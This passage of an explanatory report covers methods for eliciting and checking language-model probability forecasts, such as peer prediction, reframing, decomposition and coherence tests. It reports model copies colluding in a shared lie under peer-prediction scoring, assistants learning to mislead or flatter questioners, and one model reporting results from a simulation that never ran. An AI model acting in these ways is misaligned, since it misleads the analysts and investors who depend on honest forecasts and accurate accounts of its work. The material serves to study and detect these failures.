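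If reading a model's answer raises the probability of another model's answer from 0.20 to 0.50, the first model scores ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.10, it scores −0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models start from the same probabilities and the others are honest, no model can expect to gain by lying. This remains approximately true when their starting probabilities differ, provided the group is large and varied enough.

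The researchers first trained a model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low ones, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy without anyone supplying correct answers. The predictor was about sixty times smaller than the model it helped to correct. The method did much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, and negative in general knowledge.

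Peer prediction is least trustworthy when the participants are copies of one model, which is the easiest panel to assemble. Copies that differ only in random sampling have the same information, so a copy that answers yes has no more reason to predict yes from the others than a copy that answers no. The reasoning of the students with the sign therefore doesn't apply. Copies can also share errors. If they have all learned the same false claim about the drug, each copy's answer helps predict the others', and the false answer scores well. The analyst then gets a wrong answer even if every copy reports honestly.

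Copies of a model can also share a lie without communicating. Suppose a company's training has taught its assistant to add 0.20 to the credence it reports for each of the company's drugs. A predictor that learns this pattern can predict one inflated number from another as well as it could predict one honest number from another. Qiu and colleagues found a related failure when they told some of four copies of a model to deceive. Honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceiving, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceiving, but results were mixed with three. Their proofs don't cover collusion.

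### Pressure to please the questioner

Other rewards can also cancel the effect of a scoring rule. Training on human approval encourages sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they want to hear. One model used by Qiu and colleagues had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, though no one had instructed it to deceive. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Leng and co-authors found that the automatic graders used in such training prefer answers stated with high confidence.

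The formula for the Brier score shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that training combines the score with a bonus for optimism of b × r, because users like good news. The model then does best by minimising (r − p)² − br, which is lowest at

r = p + b/2

With a bonus rate of b = 0.30, a model that would otherwise report 0.60 reports 0.75. Any bonus moves the report away from the model's honest credence, because a proper scoring rule penalizes small misreports only lightly.

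To test for sycophancy, an analyst can give the assistant the same evidence about the trial several times and change only the outcome the questioner hopes for. If it gives a probability of success of 0.75 to someone who hopes the trial will succeed and 0.45 to someone who hopes it will fail, its answers are probably sycophantic. But a person's hopes can also be evidence, since someone who has bought the shares may know something. The analyst can rule this out by adding that the questioner is preparing for a debate and got their side by a coin toss. An honest forecaster should then give both questioners the same probability.

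An assistant may be well calibrated on questions where nobody gains from a slanted answer and still exaggerate where its maker does gain. A good score on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a drug company's assistant will give investors accurate probabilities. A regulator should score it on the company's past trials, using the prompts that investors would use. If 60% of those trials succeeded and the assistant gave each one a 0.85 probability of success, its average Brier penalty would be 0.30, compared with 0.24 if it had said 0.60 every time.

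## Does asking the same question in several ways bring out a steadier answer?

A regulator can score the assistant on finished trials. An analyst who has only the assistant's estimate of 0.60 for a trial still under way can rephrase the question and see whether the estimate changes.

Analysts ask people the same question in several ways because a gap between the answers can reveal a bias, and because averaging the answers cancels some of the errors. In 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler reported that the average of one person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and that the gain was larger when three weeks passed between them. A year later, Herzog and Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging helped more after this exercise than when people just guessed twice.

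Asking a model for several estimates in one reply saves time, but each estimate then depends on the ones already written, so separate conversations are safer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) told models that something had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

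### Ways to vary the question

| Change | Version for the drug trial | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | "Will the drug beat placebo on the trial's main measure?" | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Negate | "How likely is the trial to miss its primary endpoint?" | Agreeing with whatever the question proposes |
| Ask for a frequency | "Of 100 trials like this one, how many would succeed?" | Ignoring how often such trials succeed |
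| Reorder | Put the safety problems before the promising early results, then after them | Giving too much weight to what comes first or last |
| Add a number | Mention an irrelevant figure, such as 85, before asking | Anchoring |
| Continue a conversation | Ask after a long discussion of the drug instead of at the start | Drifting with what the user or the model has already said |

The analyst should change one thing at a time and ask each version more than once. Suppose the model's answers to a single wording vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If two wordings are each asked once, a gap of 0.12 between them is 1.7 standard errors and could easily be luck. If the average gap is still 0.12 after ten runs of each, it is more than five standard errors, and the wording almost certainly matters.

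### Combining the trial's answers

Suppose the assistant gives the trial a 0.60 chance of success in one conversation and a 0.52 chance of failure in another. In a third, it says that 55 out of 100 similar trials would succeed. If the trial must either succeed or fail, the 0.52 chance of failure implies a 0.48 chance of success.

Someone who had to trade at these prices would lose money. If the assistant paid $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the trial succeeds, and $0.52 for a ticket worth $1 if it fails, it would spend $1.12 and get back $1 whatever happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a measure of inconsistency. They imagine a market that opens at the model's prices and adjusts them as people trade, then calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. For a question and its negation, the trader does best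 by moving both prices to the average of the two answers in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The same method extends to all three of the trial's answers:

| Answer | Implied chance of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Success 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| Failure 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.080 |
| 55 in 100 | 0.55 | 0.201 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.175 |

The last row converts the average log-odds back into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.175)) = 0.54. A plain average of the probabilities also gives 0.54, and the two methods differ noticeably only near 0 and 1. For answers of 0.80 and 0.99, the plain average is about 0.90 and the log-odds average is 0.95. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to move it slightly away from that limit before averaging.

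Averaging works well here if the assistant tends to agree with the question. Suppose its credence in success is 0.54 and it adds 0.06 to the probability of whatever the analyst asks about. It will then say 0.60 for success and 0.52 for failure. The second answer implies 0.48 for success, so the two estimates average to 0.54. Suppose instead that the assistant is optimistic about the drug, and adds 0.06 to success and takes 0.06 from failure. Its answers will be 0.60 and 0.40. Negating the question doesn't reveal this bias, because both answers imply the same probability of success, which is 0.06 too high.

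More generally, if the model has a credence c, each answer is the sum of four parts:

answer = c + b + f + e

Here b is a bias common to all the framings, f is a shift peculiar to one framing, and e is chance. If the shifts are unrelated and average out to zero, then asking k framings n times each gives an average whose expected squared distance from c is

b² + σ_f² / k + σ_e² / (kn)

where σ_f and σ_e are the standard deviations of f and e. Take b = 0.05, σ_f = 0.06 and σ_e = 0.05. A single answer is typically off by 0.093, sixty runs of one wording by 0.078, and ten runs each of six wordings by 0.056. Further framings bring the error closer to 0.05 but never below it.

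The largest gap between any two answers, here 0.12, is an easy measure of the spread, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies it to paraphrases. The gap shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choice of wording, but not how close the average is to the model's credence, let alone to the trial's real prospects.

### How much do framings move current models?

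Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether a forecaster combining GPT-5.1 with web search gave a question and its opposite probabilities that sum to 1. They used 1,587 questions about future events and had another model write the opposites. With one run per question, the squared difference between the sum and 1 averaged 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared difference to 0.011, or a gap of about 11 points. Averaging would have cut pure noise to a tenth, about 0.005, so most of the disagreement was chance but some of it came from the wording.

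Forecasts of the negated questions were also less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152, although forecasting an event and forecasting its opposite require the same knowledge. Clumsy wording can make negation harder. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, and uses the more neutral "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" instead. When a prompt contains statistics, it is worth giving both rates, as in "60% of such trials succeed and 40% fail". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing identical probabilities as gains or losses changed models' recommendations, and that stating both largely removed the effect.

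Irrelevant numbers seem to affect the strongest models only slightly. Jhang asked for factual quantities after showing each model a number that was either 1.5 times the truth or the truth divided by 1.5. The prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random number generator. The anchoring index is

ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

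so it is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves in full proportion to it. Jhang found small average values for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. However, a model that remembers a fact has little reason to move, and nobody can remember the result of an unfinished trial. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Owusu and Feldman found that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate. Forecasts may therefore be easier to anchor than these results suggest.

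Frequencies help people solve some probability problems. In one such problem, a disease affects 1% of a population, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. When asked how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill, people often neglect the 1%. They do better when they hear that 100 of 10,000 people are ill, that 90 of those test positive, and that 990 healthy people do too. The answer is 90/1,080, or about 8%. All the models Jhang tested came close to the right answers in problems of this kind, so the frequency format had little room to improve them. But these problems supply every number needed, and the experiment didn't test whether asking about "100 trials like this one" makes a model pay more attention to past failures.

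The effect of a long conversation depends on what people say in it. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) followed each question with four neutral requests, such as asking the model to elaborate. Stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed by less than a point for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these figures are rough because each model answered only 15 questions. Persuasion is a bigger problem, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that persuasive follow-up messages made models much worse calibrated and more overconfident.

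### Prompts that work like prior beliefs

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere, changing the prompt but not the points. Naming the right type of curve improved the predictions and naming a wrong type made them worse, so the prompt worked like a statistician's prior. A warning that many curves would fit the same points made the predictions more varied where the points left the curve most uncertain. An irrelevant warning about the colour and smell of food had little effect, so the models weren't just reacting to being warned.

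Lei and Cooper also compared asking for each height separately with asking for all of them in one reply. The joint answers fitted together more smoothly but agreed less well with the points the model had been given, and the warning about ambiguity affected them less. Giving the models the same points in a different order could also change their final predictions, whereas a standard statistical model reached the same final state in any order.

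These experiments used numerical curves and allowed no written reasoning, so the effects on a reasoning model's forecasts could be smaller. They still cast doubt on the idea that a model has a single underlying belief about a question. Lei and Cooper use "belief" to mean the predictions a model gives under a particular prompt and way of asking, and make no claim about an inner state behind them. If forecasts work the same way, then 0.60, 0.48 and 0.55 may be three different beliefs rather than three noisy readings of one, and their average, 0.54, would be a summary of them rather than an estimate of an underlying belief.

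### When a different answer is legitimate

Before treating a disagreement as a fault, the analyst has to check that the questions are equivalent. For example, the drug might beat placebo at only one of its two doses. If this result counts as a success in the question about success and as a failure in the question about failure, both answers include its probability. A 0.12 chance of this mixed result would explain why 0.60 and 0.52 add up to 1.12, and the assistant would have made no mistake.

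The frequency question is also easy to word badly. As with the timber company's site, the chance for this trial may differ from the success rate of similar trials, because the assistant has specific information about this one. Answers of 0.60 for the trial and 55 in 100 for trials like it are compatible if this trial's early results were better than average. To make the questions equivalent, the analyst can ask about 100 hypothetical trials for which the assistant has exactly the same evidence as for this one.

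Rewording a question can also change the evidence it presents. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a scene, a claim about it, and a new sentence that made the claim more or less likely. The prompt introduced the sentence either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the "you learned" wording moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points further in the right direction. An anonymous report is weaker evidence, so some difference is reasonable. But the hearsay wording also made several models move the probability in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend.

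Numbers in a prompt can also be evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market price as the most powerful single input when a question has one, and a model that ignored it would usually forecast worse. Expert opinion isn't always so helpful. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), showing models the analysts' consensus made their earnings forecasts less accurate, even though the share that fell within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models that saw market prices stayed close to them, and an investor learns little from hearing the price repeated. An investor who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for a probability before mentioning the share price or anyone else's forecast, and then ask again with that information included.

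### Average, prefer one answer, or reconcile them

When a model answers equivalent questions differently by chance, averaging its answers is an easy way to improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues lowered their forecaster's Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142, by averaging ten runs of the same question. Reframing the question improved accuracy less. They adjusted single forecasts by the smallest amounts that made them agree with the forecasts for the negation and other logically related questions. This lowered the Brier score by only 2.8% and took about seven forecasts per question. With an older model, GPT-4o-mini, Paleka and colleagues likewise made forecasts more consistent without reliably making them more accurate.

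If one framing has predicted past trials better than the others, the analyst should give it more weight or use it alone. For Yuan and colleagues' forecaster, this would mean favouring the original question over its negation.

A more promising approach is to compare the reasons behind the answers, as analysts do when a specialist's own answers conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions together with the reasoning behind each. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Using ten runs of the same question instead improved it by 8.9%, so varying the questions added little accuracy, though it did make the forecasts more consistent. An analyst can try this without training a model by pasting the answers and their reasoning into a new conversation and asking for a single probability. Used this way,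 GPT-5.1 improved the Brier score by 5.8%, but it made the score 4.0% worse when given the conflicting forecasts without the reasoning.

### Reporting a range

Sometimes the framings still disagree after many runs, and nobody can say which is best. The analyst could then report that the chance of success is between 0.48 and 0.60. The theory of imprecise probability treats such a range as a legitimate and complete way to express uncertainty. The lower probability, 0.48, means that someone would pay at most $0.48 for a ticket worth $1 if the trial succeeds, and the upper probability, 0.60, means that they would sell one for no less than $0.60.

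A range can distinguish indifference from ignorance. An expert who has studied two evenly matched football teams and someone who has never heard of either may both give each team a 50% chance, but if asked for a range, the expert might say 48–52% and the other person 10–90%. A Beta distribution also shows how much evidence supports an estimate, but it still implies a single probability for the next event.

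Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask models for such ranges directly. Their prompt requests, for each possible answer, "the smallest probability you consider plausible" and the largest one the model considers defensible. Since only one answer can be right, the lower probabilities mustn't sum to more than 1, and the program asks again if they do. It then summarises the imprecision as

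1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

If the probability of success ranges from 0.48 to 0.60, the probability of failure ranges from 0.40 to 0.52, and the imprecision is 1 − (0.48 + 0.40) = 0.12. With only two outcomes, the imprecision equals the width of either range.

To test whether the ranges measure lack of knowledge, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini puzzles in which a hidden rule turned one string of letters into another. Some letters also became lowercase at random, which the model could not learn to predict. The ranges stayed about equally wide when the researchers added more of this randomness, but they narrowed when the model saw more examples of the rule and its errors fell. The model's ordinary stated confidence stayed too low even as its answers improved.

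The benefit on real questions depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's imprecision score separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than ordinary confidence did on all three sets of questions. On exam questions, for example, the imprecision score achieved 0.79 against 0.73 for ordinary confidence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-5 the two were nearly equal. Yang and colleagues also built ranges from the lowest and highest probabilities in five separate runs. These ranges gave the best results for GPT-5, but for Gemini they did worse than ordinary confidence on one set of questions. The model's chosen answer usually had the highest lower bound, as if the model were choosing the option with the best worst case. All these questions had known answers, and nobody has shown that models' ranges are equally informative about future events.

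Adding another framing can widen a range that runs from the lowest to the highest answer but never narrow it, and chance alone will widen it if the analyst asks often enough. It is better to average several runs of each framing before taking the range, and to list the framings next to it.

For some decisions, the range is enough. If the shares are worth buying only when the chance of success is above 0.70, the investor can reject them, because every answer fell within 0.48–0.60. If the threshold is 0.50, the investor has to find more evidence or decide how much caution to apply. Someone checking the assistant's honesty should keep the separate answers and the exact prompts, because the assistant never gave 0.54 as an answer.

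## Does breaking a question into parts help, and do the parts add up?

A direct question about the drug trial, however it is worded, requires the assistant to weigh all the evidence at once and produce one number. The analyst can instead split the question, as O'Hagan did with long-term illness among people over 85, get a probability for each part, and combine them by the laws of probability. This can bring in knowledge that the assistant neglected when answering directly. The analyst can also check the combined figure against the direct one, since the two should match.

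### Two ways to split a question

The trial's prospects depend heavily on phase 2, a smaller and earlier trial in which the drug seemed to work. With few patients, such a result can be luck. Let R mean that the phase 2 effect was real, and S that the phase 3 trial succeeds. Then

P(S) = P(R) × P(S | R) + P(not R) × P(S | not R)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose that in three separate conversations the assistant gives a 0.70 chance that the effect was real, a 0.75 chance of success if it was, and a 0.10 chance of success if it wasn't. The parts yield

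0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.555

while the direct answer was 0.60. If this gap persists over many runs, something has to give. Keeping the two conditional probabilities and the direct answer would require a 0.77 chance that the effect was real, and the analyst can ask the assistant whether it would rather accept that figure or lower its forecast.

For an outcome that needs several things to happen in turn, the formula is a product:

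P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Before patients can get a new drug through their insurance, its trial has to recruit enough people and succeed, the company has to apply for approval, the regulator has to grant it, and insurers have to agree to pay. The analyst can multiply the probabilities of these steps if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the analyst asks only how likely the regulator is to approve the drug, the assistant will allow for the chance that the trial fails, and multiplying its answer by the trial's chance of success counts the risk of failure twice. The product also covers only one route, so if the company could win approval on the strength of another trial, the analyst has to add the probability of that route.

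### How errors in the parts carry through

Long chains are unreliable when the assistant makes the same error at every step. If each of five steps has a 0.9 chance, the whole chain has a 0.9⁵ = 0.59 chance. If the assistant is slightly too cautious and reports 0.8 each time, the product is 0.33, which makes a likely outcome look unlikely. Errors of the same size in random directions would partly cancel, typically moving the product by about 0.15 instead of 0.26. But one model answers all five questions, so any caution it learned in training probably affects them all.

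Splitting by cases is safer in this respect because the result is a weighted average. If the assistant overstates both conditional probabilities by 0.05, the total is also too high by 0.05.

Random error is another matter. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed in 1988 how it carries through from the parts to the whole. If the three answers about the trial have independent errors with standard deviations σ_R, σ₁ and σ₀, the standard deviation of the total is roughly

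√[(0.75 − 0.10)² σ_R² + 0.70² σ₁² + 0.30² σ₀²]

With an error of 0.08 in every part, the total error comes to 0.080, so asking three questions leaves the analyst as uncertain as one direct answer with the same error would. Splitting the question helps only if some part is easier to judge than the whole. Suppose the analyst has good records of how often promising phase 2 results hold up, and using them halves the error in P(R) to 0.04. The total error then falls to 0.066.

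The evidence on people is similar. In 1994 MacGregor and Armstrong reported that splitting a quantity into factors made people's estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and they were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate otherwise. They studied quantities rather than probabilities, but a figure like 0.60 is not extreme, so their result gives little reason to expect that splitting this question would by itself make the estimate much more accurate.

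### The choice of parts sways the answer

How a question is divided affects the probabilities people give. Tversky and Koehler's support theory, as Li, He and Li (2026) summarise it in *Beyond Calibration*, predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities sum to more than 1. It also predicts that people judge an event more probable when it is "unpacked" into the ways it could happen. Fox and Clemen later argued that people start by giving each listed category an equal share and then adjust too little, which would explain O'Hagan's result with the Olympic medals.

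A small calculation shows what such a bias could do to the trial. Suppose the assistant's credence in success is 0.60, and its answer is 80% that credence and 20% an equal share for each outcome on the list:

| Outcomes the analyst lists | Reported chance of success |
|---|---|
| Success; failure | 0.58 |
| Success; failure from weak effect; failure from side effects; early stop | 0.53 |
| Success at both doses; at the low dose only; at the high dose only; failure | 0.63 |

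An analyst who asks about the ways a trial can fail would therefore get a more pessimistic forecast than one who asks about doses.

It is less clear whether models have this bias. Li and colleagues tested for the patterns that support theory predicts, using 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. For medical research questions, for example, the labels were affirmative, negative and inconclusive. They asked separately whether each label was right. The probabilities from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 items, much as support theory predicts for people. But token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, summed to only 0.71. Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Both gave "either X or Y" slightly *less* probability than "not Z", although the two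 meant the same thing.

Corrections developed for people's estimates therefore can't simply be applied to models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that the percentages models attach to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" come closer to summing to 100 than people's do.

Putting all the outcomes into one multiple-choice question forces the probabilities to sum to 1, but it also changes them in other ways. Li and colleagues rescaled the separate answers to sum to 1, and the results still differed from the multiple-choice probabilities by about 0.10 for Jev and 0.09 for Qwen. They always used three labels, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a longer list of possible failures would lower the probability a model gives to the trial succeeding. An analyst can find out by trying two or three different lists, and should distrust a forecast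 that changes with the list.

### Do model forecasters gain from it?

The most direct test so far favours decomposition. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had web-searching agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, gather evidence on them, and later determine the answers. On a subset of the questions, breaking each one into subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, or about 6%, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues gained by asking one question ten times and averaging the answers. However, the subquestions also brought additional research, and Bosse and colleagues present the result as evidence that extra effort improves forecasts. A forecaster that read more about the undivided question might have improved as much.

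Telling a model to break a question into parts, without giving it new information, seems to do little to improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared dozens of prompts with a plain one. Instructions to split an event into components, split the remaining time into periods, or multiply rough guesses at the factors made no significant difference to accuracy. An instruction to reason by Bayes' rule made forecasts significantly worse, raising the Brier score by about 0.03. Newer models are better at arithmetic than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, but arithmetic may not have been the problem. If a model's guesses at the parts are no better than its guess at the whole, combining them correctly won't make the forecast more accurate.

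For the drug trial, splitting on the phase 2 result is worth doing if the analyst can look up how often such results hold up or have the assistant research the two cases separately. Otherwise, the 0.555 is mainly useful as a check on the 0.60.

### Do the answers obey the laws of probability?

Researchers have run checks of this kind on many questions at once. An early study, by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave four models 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. The models estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. The researchers then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, such as

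P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models all broke the rules, though the larger models did so less than the smaller ones. Their errors followed the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged near zero. Sums with one extra added term were too high, and those with two extra were too high by about twice as much.

A single, perfectly coherent credence could produce this pattern if something pulls every reported number towards 0.50. Suppose the assistant reports 0.8 times its credence plus 0.1. Let A be the trial's success, with a credence of 0.60, and B the company running another trial of the drug. The credence that the trial fails and the company runs another is 0.20, so the credence in A or B is 0.80. The assistant reports 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, and

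0.58 + 0.26 − 0.74 = 0.10

where the credences themselves give exactly zero. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation of this sort, in which each answer mixes a few mental samples of the event with a cautious prior, although their data fit a rival theory based on random noise equally well. Either way, incoherent reports don't prove that there are several beliefs behind them.

Part of the incoherence can come from the method of measurement. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, but the probabilities it wrote out summed to 1.05. Coherent probabilities would sum to 1, so whether the model's total appears too low or too high depends on which method an analyst uses.

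An analyst can check a model's coherence today but must wait a year for the drug trial to report, so it would be useful if coherence indicated accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using a range of 2024 models, ten logical checks, and questions drawn from prediction markets or written from news articles. The best indicator was the multiplication rule, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B). Across forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions, so the more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. For splitting by cases, the rule behind the 0.555, they were 0.20 and −0.11, though a second measure of inconsistency gave 0.77 and 0.06.

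Some of these correlations arise because better models tend to be better at everything. Many of the checks are also easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, rewording and splitting by cases. It fails the multiplication rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, and this may be one reason that rule is more informative.

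### Repairing incoherent answers

If a set of answers breaks the rules, the analyst can adjust them until they fit. There is a mathematical argument for doing so. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Take the assistant's 0.60 for success and 0.52 for failure, and replace them with 0.54 and 0.46. The average Brier penalty on the two questions changes as follows:

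| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds | 0.2152 | 0.2116 |
| Trial fails | 0.2952 | 0.2916 |

The repaired pair scores better whether or not the event happens. In general, if the model gives q to an event and r to its opposite, averaging q with 1 − r lowers the mean penalty by exactly (q + r − 1)²/4.

The guarantee covers the pair of questions, but the investor cares about only one. If the trial succeeds, the repaired 0.54 has a penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.16 for the original 0.60. Averaging can also fail to improve on the original question's score if the negated question was answered badly. The forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested scored worse on negated questions (0.176) than on the originals (0.152), so its mean score for a pair was 0.164. Since the mean of (q + r − 1)² was 0.047, plain averaging should lower that score by about 0.012, which only brings it back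 to the 0.152 of the original questions.

Paleka and colleagues automated such repairs. Their program writes questions logically related to the original, gets GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for all of them, finds the prices at which a trader could no longer make a guaranteed profit, and returns the repaired forecast. It can then repeat the process on its own output. Forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, most of all for negation and least for splitting by cases. The improvement didn't reliably extend to other checks or to accuracy.

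Repairing a model's answers to satisfy a rule doesn't even guarantee that they will satisfy that rule. In an example from the paper, a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging each answer with the next gives 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which are still 0.10 apart.

### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

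The parts also determine how the assistant should respond to news. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the phase 2 effect was real, given that the phase 3 trial succeeds, is

P(R | S) = P(R) × P(S | R) / P(S) = 0.525 / 0.555 = 0.95

If the trial fails, the chance becomes 0.175 / 0.445 = 0.39. The average of the two updated chances, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 0.70, and it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this requirement.

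*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models with only the first stage of training, larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were better at working out a hidden fact from accumulating evidence, but that this didn't reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next.

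Reasoning makes a bigger difference where the problem supplies all the numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins that no model could have read about, and experiments to tell them apart. They gave the models every probability needed and asked them to identify a protein from the results. In one case the correct probability of the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643 when it had to respond at once and 0.967 when it could reason first.

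Reasoning wasn't enough when the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a computer simulation but couldn't run one, and in one case it reported results from a simulation that never took place. It gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When it had a programming tool, it ran the simulation and gave 0.266. An analyst who wants a model to combine many probabilities should let it write code, or do the calculation separately.

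A forecast about a real drug has no such list of correct inputs, and strict Bayesian updating may not be the best policy for it. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some came close to Bayes' rule, while others followed rules of thumb the models had learned. The rules of thumb often did better on tasks that depended on the updated beliefs, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

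For example, suppose the assistant starts at 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and reads two favourable press reports. It considers each report twice as likely if the trial is going well. Exact updating that treats the reports as independent gives odds of 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6, or a probability of 0.86. But if both reports repeat the same leak, the second adds no evidence and the answer should be 0.75. A forecaster that discounts repeated good news would come closer to this than one that applies the formula and wrongly assumes independence.

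### One conversation or several

The results of all these tests can depend on whether the model sees its other answers. Filbry and colleagues tested three rules on questions about future events, with ten scenarios for each rule: an event and its opposite should have probabilities that sum to 1; two wordings of one event should get the same probability; and a harder threshold should never be more likely than an easier one. When they asked each question in a new conversation, three models broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions one after another in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30.

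Some of the separate answers were far from consistent. Gemini put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 at 35%, and the chance of no blockade or quarantine at 88%. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass in October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but lack a representation that persists across conversations. They may be right, but the violation rates are weak evidence for this because the researchers counted any discrepancy, however small. Suppose a model has one fixed credence, and each reply misses it by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 before the model rounds to the nearest 0.05. Its answers for an event and its opposite would still fail to sum to exactly 1 about 73% of the time. Such errors alone don't explain gaps as large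 as the one for Taiwan, but a few examples can't show how common those gaps are. Repeating each question and reporting the average size of the gap would better test whether the answers come from a single belief.

Answers within a conversation may be coherent because the model can calculate one from another. After writing 35% for a blockade, it can get 65% for no blockade by subtraction, without using any belief about Taiwan. A result from Li and colleagues fits this explanation. When they asked Jev all ten questions about an item in a single request, in shuffled order, its answers were no more coherent than when they asked the questions separately. Jev returns probabilities instead of writing a conversation, so it may not use its earlier answers to produce later ones. But its design isn't public, and it may differ from chat models in other ways that matter.

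A model's earlier answers can also change its later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told two small models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one reply, and recorded the probability of each option before each new answer. The probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They shouldn't have drifted in any direction on average, because the models learned nothing new about the question. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt included five answers that the model had given to the same question in separate conversations.

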